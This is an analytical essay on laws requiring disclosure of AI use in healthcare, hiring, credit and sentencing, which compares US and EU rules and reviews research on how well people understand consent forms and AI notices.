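The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024), in force since 1 January 2025, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about clinical information. According to the law firm BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare*, each message must contain a disclaimer that generative AI produced it and clear instructions for reaching a human. Voice recordings must include the disclaimer at the start and end, and videos must show it throughout. Messages about appointments and bills fall outside the law, according to another law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *California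 Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers* (2024).

The main exemption is for messages that a licensed or certified clinician has read and reviewed. It was added late to the bill, and the Medical Board of California (2024) listed it among the recent amendments in August of that year. The exemption lets a clinic use AI for every message it sends without telling anyone, provided that a clinician reads each one first, so disclosure is required only when no qualified person has reviewed the message.

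A patient would find it useful to know that no clinician had read the message. The disclaimer states only that AI generated it, so she would have to know about the exemption to work this out.

The exemption, as reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 1339.75*, also sets no standard for the review, so a doctor who only skims the drafts could claim to have read and reviewed them. Texas's SB 1188, by contrast, requires practitioners both to review the records that AI creates and to disclose their diagnostic use of AI.

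Recent professional guidance is closer to Texas on this point. Mello, Char and Xu would tell patients about AI-drafted replies even when a doctor has read them, and Koliou and colleagues' scale likewise makes no allowance for a clinician's review. The best argument for California's rule is that it gives clinics a reason to have clinicians read what AI writes, since reviewed messages need no disclaimer. That review helps patients more than a label does, provided it actually happens.

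The AI Act uses human review in a similar way for published text. Under Article 50(4), as the European Commission summarises it, an organisation that uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A campaign could therefore publish an AI-written article on a new transport tax without a label once an editor had checked it and taken responsibility for it.

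### A scan, a reply and a campaign

The laws diverge most clearly when applied to the same three cases.

| Law | AI helps a radiologist read a scan | A doctor sends an AI-drafted reply | A campaign chatbot talks to a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | No notice to the patient | No notice if the doctor properly reviews it and sends it | The voter must learn that it is AI |
| California, SB 243 | Not covered | Not covered | Usually not covered |
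| Italy, Article 7(3) | Patient has a right to know | Patient has a right to know | Not covered |
| Texas, SB 1188 | Doctor must disclose | Doctor must disclose if AI helped with diagnosis or treatment | Not covered |
| Texas, HB 149 | Depends on whether the patient "interacts" with the system | Unclear, for the same reason | Health care rule doesn't apply |
| California, AB 3030 | Not covered, unless AI also writes the result letter | Disclaimer only if no clinician has read it | Not covered |

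Patients whose radiologists use AI have a right to know this in Italy, and in Texas their doctors must tell them. Neither California law requires anyone to tell them. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act doesn't require that patients in France be told, because they never interact with the software.

The European rule has a practical weakness when AI drafts a reply for a doctor to send. The European Commission exempts only messages that a human has properly reviewed and sent, and warns providers that the mere possibility of human review is not enough. But the duty rests on the company that made the software, which may be unable to tell whether a doctor read a given draft. The company could design the software to label any draft that the doctor sends within seconds of opening it, though the Commission doesn't ask for this in its guidelines. AB 3030 puts the duty on the clinic, which can at least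 ask its doctors to read drafts before sending them.

Of these laws, only the AI Act clearly applies to the campaign chatbot. SB 243 would cover the chatbot only if it could meet voters' social needs and keep up a relationship with them, as a friendly chatbot that remembered each voter might. An older California law, in force since 2019, forbids hiding a bot's identity to deceive people and influence their vote, but the campaign can avoid liability by disclosing that the chatbot is a bot. Under Article 3 of Italy's law, AI must not damage the freedom of democratic debate through unlawful interference, but the article does not require any notice to voters.

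The European Commission says that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, must disclose on whose behalf they are acting as well as that they are artificial. If a chatbot that contacts voters on its own counts as an agent, voters would learn which group was behind it, which would help them weigh its arguments far more than the AI label would. But a court could reject this reading, because the Commission itself describes Article 50(1) as requiring only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. Even on the Commission's reading, the chatbot wouldn't have to reveal what the group had instructed it to achieve.

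### Facts no law asks for

None of these provisions mentions error rates, how well the AI performs in particular groups of patients, how much weight its output carries in a given case, or who paid for the advice. In Italy or Texas, a woman from the subgroup in the screening example would learn that her clinic uses AI, but not that the software misses more cancers in women like her.

The laws would have done little for Practice Fusion's patients either. If its opioid alert had run on AI and SB 1188 had been in force, a Texas doctor who followed the alert would have had to tell patients that she used AI. She could not have told them that Purdue had paid for the alert, because she apparently didn't know.

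Legislators had practical reasons to limit disclosure rules to simple facts. A doctor can state in one sentence that she uses AI, and a medical board can check whether she did. An error rate for one group of patients may not exist, and when it does, somebody has to explain it. The AI Act contains fuller requirements for high-risk systems, but those for AI medical devices apply only from August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*. The Act will also require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty, which matters for hiring, also concerns the fact that AI is used.

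These laws set minimums, and other duties still apply. The European Commission notes that consumer law may require a company to tell customers, before they sign up, that a subscription service runs on AI, even if this is obvious. Data protection law has its own rules on informing people, and informed consent still applies. AB 3030 exempts a California doctor from including a disclaimer in an AI-written message about a scan if she has read it, but the exemption lifts only AB 3030's own requirements. If she knows that the software often misses cancers in women like her patient, the exemption is no defence for failing to tell the patient.

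## What should people be told when they cannot refuse?

The reasonable-patient standard assumes that the patient has a choice. Canterbury could have declined the back operation, and Montgomery could have asked for a caesarean. A defendant cannot turn down a sentence, a benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a different welfare system, and a job applicant who objects to ranking software can usually avoid it only by withdrawing. If a fact were material only when it bore on a decision to accept or refuse, almost nothing about the software used in these people's cases would be material to them.

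People who cannot refuse AI involvement still have other decisions to make. A fact is material to them if a reasonable person in their position would be likely to give it weight in deciding how to prepare, whether to correct an error, whether to contest the outcome, or where else to go. Mello, Char and Xu make a similar allowance in their framework for hospitals, since a patient who can't opt out of a tool may still be able to act on knowing about it.

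Timing matters more here than in medicine. Much of what a rejected job applicant needs to know doesn't exist until the employer has made its decision, whereas a surgeon's warning is useless after the operation.

| What she wants to do | What she needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | What the software assesses, and how to ask for an adjustment | Before the decision |
| Correct an error | Which data about her it used | Before or after |
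| Contest the outcome | How much its output counted, and why the employer thinks its criteria are relevant | After |
| Find another route | Who supplied the score, and who else relies on it | After |

The last row matters most to borrowers, because a woman whose bank rejected her over a credit agency's score will probably fare no better at another bank that buys the same score.

### Vredenburgh's argument

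*The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the police arrest Josef K. and nobody tells him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't show that he is innocent, and he couldn't have avoided the arrest by following them. Vredenburgh says he lacks "informed self-advocacy", the abilities to influence the rules, to plan one's conduct around them, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

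She thinks people have a weighty interest in these abilities wherever an institution is hierarchical and non-voluntary. In a hierarchy, some people make and apply rules for others. An institution is non-voluntary if it can coerce people, or if it distributes goods that they can't reasonably do without. This interest can therefore apply to a job applicant even though she is always free to withdraw. She needs a job from somebody, and avoiding one employer's software helps her little if the others use something similar.

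Following T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh holds that a weighty interest amounts to a right only if the protection works better than the alternatives and imposes a tolerable burden. She argues that two kinds of explanation meet these conditions. A causal explanation describes what people generally have to do to get a good result under the rules. A normative explanation states the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case.

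Kyle Behm's case shows why Vredenburgh wants people to be told the reasons for a rule as well as the rule. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for low-skilled service jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that enforces employment law. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if his father had not been a lawyer. Behm would have had the same evidence but probably done nothing with it, because a score alone gives a layman no reason to suspect that the test is bad. If an employer has to state why it thinks the test predicts good work, the applicant has something to dispute.

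A general explanation of how a system works can be enough to help people challenge its decisions. Australia's welfare agency used an algorithm that spread a claimant's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights and sent a debt notice if the result was too high for the benefits she had received. Suppose a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The algorithm would treat her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she had no work, so she could wrongly receive a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people in her position could correct the mistake without knowing how the agency had processed their own file. A one-sentence explanation of the averaging was more useful to them than a notice that the agency used an automated system.

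### Gaming, cost and notices nobody can use

Explaining a rule can help people cheat. If applicants learn that hiring software favours a certain phrase, they will soon all use it, and the employer will learn nothing from it. Vredenburgh replies that causal explanations should describe what produces the outcome the institution wants, so that people who act on them improve. She gives the example of a university ranking that counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare. Universities that know only this proxy may build gyms without making students better off. Knowing what improves welfare would let them work on that instead.

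This deals with only part of the problem, because she also wants institutions to disclose their rules, and a crude rule is easy to game once people know it. But most facts that help people contest a decision don't help anyone cheat. A claimant who points out that she had no income in March, or an applicant who corrects the date she left her last job, isn't deceiving anyone. The risk of gaming is a good reason to keep scoring weights from applicants beforehand, but not to hide from a rejected applicant what the software recorded about her.

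Cost is a harder problem, because an explanation simple enough for most people to follow may leave out what mattered, and one tailored to each person could be very expensive. Vredenburgh settles for a high-level description of the rules, plus free experts who help people use it. She quotes an Indiana state senator on what happened when the state automated its welfare system. People received notices that they had failed to cooperate, and they no longer had a caseworker to tell them which document was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice a pattern that no single claimant could, such as one personality test that keeps people with bipolar disorder out of work.

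Some philosophers think the effort to explain automated decisions is misplaced. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people want may be impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg conclude that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* (2025), an announcement by the research group MINT.

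Checking outcomes is the better way to find out whether software rejects too many disabled applicants, but it won't reveal that one woman's file contains somebody else's criminal record. She needs to see the data to discover that, but she doesn't need to understand how a neural network works. Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation. She would rule out opaque procedures in some high-stakes cases where institutions impose harms or grant entitlements, but she expects less of a single employer's decision, and she doesn't claim that Behm's case entitles every rejected applicant to an explanation. She also accepts that explaining why an agency refused someone benefits achieves little if that person can't appeal.

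### When a score is the decision

European data protection law already links the right to information with the right to contest a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless a contract requires the decision, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must have safeguards, which for contract and consent include the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide it without a request.

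For years it was unclear whether these rules applied to a company that only supplies a score. In a case that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided in December 2023, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

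If that defence had succeeded, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation because it decided nothing, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Practice Fusion's patients were in a similar position because their doctors didn't know about the payment behind the alert. The CJEU prevented this outcome in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by treating the score itself as the decision when the third party "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depended on the German court's factual finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

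The same reasoning could help the applicant ranked 240th, whose file the recruiter never opens. If an outside firm ranks the candidates and the employer interviews only the top 20, the ranking decides her case just as SCHUFA's score decided OQ's. But she would have to show that the employer works this way, which would be hard for her to find out. An employer that reads every file and gives the ranking some weight would probably fall outside Article 22, even if the ranking made the difference in her rejection.

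### What an explanation has to contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she couldn't afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

The Viennese court that heard CK's case appointed an expert, who thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU asked for something simpler. The company must explain "the procedure and principles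 actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how, even if the system is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

Suppose the company had told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could have checked whether it had the right moving date and decided whether to wait or try another operator. She still wouldn't have known why a recent move should count against someone who wants a €10 phone contract. Vredenburgh's normative explanation would have to give that reason, and CK would need it to argue that the criterion is unfair.

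The company had also relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would expose a business secret. The CJEU held that a member state can't settle the conflict between access and secrecy in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. This answers the trade secret objection well because someone outside the company examines the claim.

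The remedy is slow, however, and few people would go through it for a phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed CK an explanation. She then got nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought she had received enough. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling.

The duty in Article 26 of the AI Act to tell people about high-risk systems will cover more cases than Article 22 of the GDPR. It includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, even those that only assist with a decision, so an employer who reads every file must still give notice if it uses such a system. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, and this duty now applies from December 2027. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role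 and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful.

### A warning addressed to the judge

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. According to the court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the report prepared for his sentencing included a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, treats the algorithm as a trade secret.

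Loomis argued that he couldn't verify information the judge had relied on. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state replied that he had seen his scores and itemised answers and could have challenged any mistakes. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously allowed judges to consider the scores, within limits. The developer's account, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, emphasises that independent factors supported the sentence, so the score had not determined it. But the court required future sentencing reports to caution in writing, among other things, that the method is proprietary, and to state how far researchers have validated it.

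Loomis could therefore correct an error in the report, such as an arrest that never happened, but he had little means of contesting the score. He couldn't have known if the program gave too much weight to his age or neighbourhood. An explanation like the one the CJEU suggested for CK, showing how far his score depended on each answer, would have helped him without revealing the whole formula.

The cautions inform the judge, which makes sense because she can give the score less weight or ignore it, while the defendant can't refuse it. But learning that the method is secret doesn't help her determine whether a score is too high or too low, so she has little basis for adjusting it. Wisconsin also left the method secret, whereas the CJEU lets a court or regulator examine the withheld information.

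### New York's missing notices

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, tested notice on a large scale. Employers that use an automated tool to score, classify or recommend candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for an alternative process, but employers don't have to grant it.

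The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators regard a ratio of 0.8 or less as a sign of possible discrimination. Vredenburgh thinks employers should have to justify their method when there is evidence of this kind. But as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes, New York's law does not require employers to do anything if an audit finds a disparity.

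In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13 (about 3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its software is covered and may decide that its recruiters rely too little on the tool for the law to apply. An applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, uses one that falls outside the law, or is breaking the law. Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools are fair or that employers with worse results didn't publish theirs.

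In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them, and that the city had most trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing. A system that waits for complaints will miss these cases in particular, because applicants don't complain about a tool they don't know exists.

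The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law 25*, 2026). Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation and notes that the new law drops the duty to carry out impact assessments. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though a court challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

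Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education, insurance and public benefits. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. This is a lower threshold than the CJEU's "draws strongly", and it gives employers less room than New York's law to decide that their ranking software isn't covered.

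The organisation must give notice before it uses the software, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the organisation must give her a plain description of the decision and of the software's role within 30 days. She can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the categories and sources of the personal data it used. She can also correct factual errors and request a review by someone with the authority to change the result. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence rather than default to the software's output.

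This comes close to what she could use, and it arrives in time. But the organisation must offer the review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable", and she can't demand that it correct a score or prediction. The text also doesn't require the organisation to explain why it uses its criteria. It can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells her it is doing so. Unlike in Europe, no regulator or court automatically checks the trade secret claim.

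The law also requires less disclosure to patients than to job applicants. Most healthcare providers are exempt except when they make employment decisions, and they only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. So if a Denver hospital's software helps reject a nurse's job application, the hospital will have to explain the software's role to her, but this law won't require it to do the same for a patient whose treatment the software helped choose.

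Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law, and he must usually give offenders 60 days to fix a violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the extra work in the first year, the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time post. In October 2026 his department published draft rules and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the promise is vague and not binding, and asks for a grace period of at least a year. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, want the rules strengthened. If the attorney general looks only for egregious cases, an employer that quietly omits its notices has little more to fear than it did in New York, because the rejected applicant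 can't sue and may never learn that there was anything to report.

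## Do people understand what they are told?

An applicant who receives every notice that Colorado's law promises her may still not know what the software did with her application. Comprehension is what a person can correctly report about the disclosed facts, rather than what she was given to read or feels she understood. Most of the evidence about comprehension comes from clinical trials, because participants normally have to give informed consent and other researchers can later ask them what they agreed to.

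### What trial participants know

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of people who had joined a trial, turned one down or enrolled a child in one. Many trials are randomised, meaning chance decides who gets which treatment. Some give one group a placebo, an inactive treatment that looks like the real one.

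| What people understood | Share |
|---|---|
| They could leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The trial had risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Each figure comes from a different set of studies, so the table doesn't describe one group of people. The two figures for risk probably differ partly because of how the researchers asked. People who had to answer in their own words did worse on several points, including naming a risk, than people who picked an answer from a list. Critically ill patients were also less likely to be able to name a risk, and people with less education were less likely to understand randomisation, placebos or their freedom to leave.

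Tam and colleagues found no improvement on any of these points over 30 years. They suggest that people may have reached the limit of what they can take in, that trials have become harder to explain, that researchers have not tried hard enough, or that the analysis lacked the statistical power to detect a change.

*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) took a stricter approach, leaving out interviews and keeping only 14 studies whose questionnaires tested what participants knew. Understanding was generally lower than in the earlier review and varied widely between studies. The share of participants who understood randomisation ranged from 10% to 96%. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7% of participants knew about the side effects. In the same trial, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural participants.

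A newer review, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), pooled 117 studies and put understanding of randomisation at 39.4% and of placebos at 4.8%. The placebo figure is less than a tenth of the earlier one, and its margin of error is only 0.4 points either way, which is hard to believe when individual studies disagree so widely. The reviews agree that people understand their right to refuse better than they understand how a trial works, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

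People are also poor judges of their own understanding. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 105 people in arthritis and other rheumatology trials in Argentina. Just over half (51.4%) rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested, and 27.6% scored low. Most participants recalled reading the whole consent form. *Closing the loop* reports a similar gap among participants in an antiseptics trial who were sent a summary of the results. Of the 145 who answered, 97.2% called the summary easy to understand, but 37.9% picked the correct interpretation.

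### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these tests measure recall. Researchers tested some participants before they had signed and others years after the trial, so someone who answered wrongly may have understood at the time and since forgotten. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska found only one study, of people with multiple sclerosis in Italy, that let participants look up the answers in the consent form. In that study, nearly everyone who found the right passage correctly answered the question about benefits, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

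Testing recall can also overstate understanding. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, whether they had watched a video or read a form. About 35% of each group correctly answered the one question that required them to draw a conclusion from the facts.

There is less evidence about what patients understand in ordinary care. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think these patients probably understand less than trial participants, because doctors take more trouble to explain a trial than a routine treatment. This is plausible, but they had little data to test it. *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* compared trial patients with routine patients at a single cancer centre. In both groups, 20% could not correctly name their cancer, even though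 the trial patients had gone through a long consent procedure.

### The therapeutic misconception

Therapeutic misconception is a more serious mistake than forgetting a side effect. A person who has it believes that researchers designed a trial's procedures to benefit him, as a doctor would in ordinary care, when they designed them to answer a scientific question. Tam and colleagues estimate that 62.4% of participants do not have this misconception, so more than a third do. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials in which 29% agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure.

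Murphy, McCaughan and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, interviewed 16 patients with incurable cancer in Belfast and 18 of the doctors and nurses who recruit for trials there. One patient explained that a computer would allocate him to a treatment at random. He added that staff would enter details of his condition and the computer would show which treatment was more appropriate, so he expected to get the stronger one because his symptoms were severe. He might well have passed a test of recall, because he used the words "computer random selection" himself. But he had fitted them into his existing belief that hospital staff and their machines pick whatever suits each patient best. Other patients agreed to take part and then asked the doctor which treatment he was going to pick for them.

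Patients' trust in the doctor made the mistake harder to correct. Many assumed that he would not offer them anything unwise, and they heard mainly the encouraging parts of what he said.

*Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* distinguishes this misconception from a therapeutic misestimation, in which the participant knows what a trial is for but badly overestimates the likely benefit or underestimates the risk. It reports the view that the misconception is always an ethical problem, while the importance of a misestimation depends on its size and on the person. For example, underestimating the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips is a worse mistake for a violinist than for most people.

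People can make both kinds of mistake about AI. A woman who thinks screening software misses one cancer in ten when it misses one in four is wrong about the size of a risk. A voter who takes the campaign group's chatbot for a neutral adviser is wrong about its purpose, even if she knows it is a machine.

### What improves comprehension

Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, compared three versions of a consent form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a trial of a stroke drug. The original was 21 pages long. The second version was 14 pages, with shorter sentences, simpler words, the risks in tables and the clinic visits on a timeline. The third was three pages and followed a template by the US Food and Drug Administration. The researchers randomly gave one version to each of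 334 American adults, who imagined that they were patients deciding whether to join the trial. The participants then answered 14 questions without being able to look back at the form.

| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average test score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Knew the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly on randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
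| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The 14-point gain from rewriting alone suggests that people have not reached the limit of what they can understand. The last row shows again that people's own impressions are a poor guide to how much they understood. Less than a third of those who read the original form knew the drug's most common risk, yet 93% felt well informed. The three-page form was the easiest to read by the usual formula, but its readers scored ten points below those who had 14 pages, so readability scores are not a reliable measure of comprehension either. The participants were healthy people reading on a screen, with no doctor to question and no illness to worry about, and the rewritten form might do better or worse with hospital patients.

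*Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution* (Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues, 2024) also found that adults in Georgia scored significantly better after reading a simplified form. Getting the form in one's own language matters at least as much. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, 91 people with limited English took part in a simulated consent to treatment for myeloma, a blood cancer. Only 34.8% of those who got the form just in English understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 60.0% of those who also got it in their own language.

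Video has done less to improve understanding. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 interventions from randomised trials. According to Tam and colleagues' summary, better forms and longer conversations improved understanding, while multimedia did not. A 2026 trial, *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, compared plain text with text plus a video of a physician, a patient or an animation. In all four groups, between 84% and 87% of people got at least five of seven questions right, so the videos had little room to improve on text alone.

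The most promising method is teach-back, which is also one of the cheapest. The doctor asks the patient to explain in her own words what she has heard, corrects any mistakes and asks again. Koliou and colleagues cite a systematic review in which comprehension improved in all three trials of spoken consent with teach-back or a similar check, and with 11 of 13 interactive digital tools. Three trials are not many, but there is good reason to expect the method to work, because asking "do you have any questions?" only helps patients who know that they have misunderstood, and most of the Argentine participants did not know this. But few doctors use teach-back. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* mentions a 2021 survey in which 17% of American trainee doctors said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to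 them.

AI can rewrite consent forms in seconds. Koliou and colleagues report that the language model GPT-4 lowered the reading level of forms from 15 academic medical centres from university level to about that of a 14-year-old, but none of the studies they reviewed showed that patients understood the AI-written versions better. In a Korean study of forms for liver surgery, reviewers rated the descriptions of the risks lower after the model shortened the sentences. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80% of people said that GPT-4's summaries of cancer trial forms had improved their understanding, though this was a self-rating. The model also made errors when it went beyond the original text. A clinic that uses AI to simplify its forms would need to test its patients' understanding, as Emanuel and colleagues did.

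### What people understand about AI

In the Pew survey by Yam and colleagues, 16% of American adults said a provider had used AI in their care. When asked how well they understood its use, 22% of this group said very or extremely well, 44% somewhat well, and 32% not too well or not at all. So only about 3.5% of all adults both knew of AI in their care and thought they understood its use very or extremely well. Some of them probably overestimate their understanding, as people do after reading consent forms.

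Surveys and experiments on AI disclosure have mostly asked whether people want it, find it readable and trust a tool more because of it. Far fewer appear to have tested what people can correctly report after reading an AI notice, so evidence from clinical trials has to serve as a rough guide.

This evidence applies only partly to AI notices. Much of the trouble with consent forms comes from their length, and an AI notice may be a single sentence. Most people could probably remember "AI helped to read your scan" well enough to pass a recall test. Working out what the sentence means for them is harder, and two-thirds of the rheumatology participants got that sort of question wrong. A patient might suppose, for instance, that the software read the scan alone.

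A useful test would check what people can conclude from a notice. After reading a breast clinic's notice, a woman could be asked whether a person looked at her scan and whether she could have had it read without the software. If the notice reports that the software finds fewer cancers in one group of women, she could also be asked whether she belongs to that group and what a woman in it might sensibly do. She should be able to keep the notice in front of her while she answers, because in real life she could reread it.

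### Does poor understanding void consent?

On what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, researchers must disclose certain facts because participants must understand them, and a participant who fails to understand one of them has not validly consented. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on human beings, requires doctors to ensure that a person has understood the information before seeking consent. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defended a version of the view in 1986. They argued that consent is an autonomous authorisation, and that a person can authorise a procedure autonomously only if he understands the facts about it that he would consider relevant to his decision.

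On this view, if about half of participants do not understand randomisation, about half of the consents to randomised trials are invalid, and the researchers have experimented on those people without permission. Defenders of the view can weaken the requirement to a rough grasp of the most serious and most common harms, but many consents would still be invalid, since only 54.9% of participants could name even one risk.

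Few people in research ethics seem willing to turn away everyone who fails to understand what they are told. Millum and Bromwich describe a panel of experts who agreed on the facts a person must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand all of them, even after reviewing the material and retaking a test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who had not understood them. Their reluctance suggests that they never held the standard view, that valid consent requires understanding, quite as firmly as they thought. It doesn't refute that view, because people who depend on research have reasons to want it to continue.

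Millum and Bromwich argue against it with two invented cases. A drug has four risks, A, B, C and D. One researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks, and the participant understands her and agrees. Another researcher knows about A, B and C, but mentions only A and B and the possibility of unknown risks. Her participant also understands everything she says and agrees. The consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, yet the two participants understand exactly the same things. The second consent must therefore be invalid because the researcher withheld a risk she knew about, which gave her improper control over the decision.

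On their account, disclosure mainly protects people from that kind of control. Whoever asks for consent must reveal what she knows, has reason to think relevant, and could reasonably be expected to mention. The person who consents needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to agree to.

*Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) illustrates the difference with two examples. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn had live cancer cells injected into 22 chronically ill patients. The doctor who sought consent for most of the injections called them a skin test for immunity. The researchers thought it immaterial that the cells were cancerous, because the body would reject any foreign cells. The patients' consent was void because it was obtained by fraud. In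 the second, invented example, Dawn wants to join an asthma study. She gets a clear consent form, grows bored after two minutes, returns to the television and signs anyway. Bromwich and Millum think her consent may be valid, because she had a fair opportunity to understand and chose not to use it.

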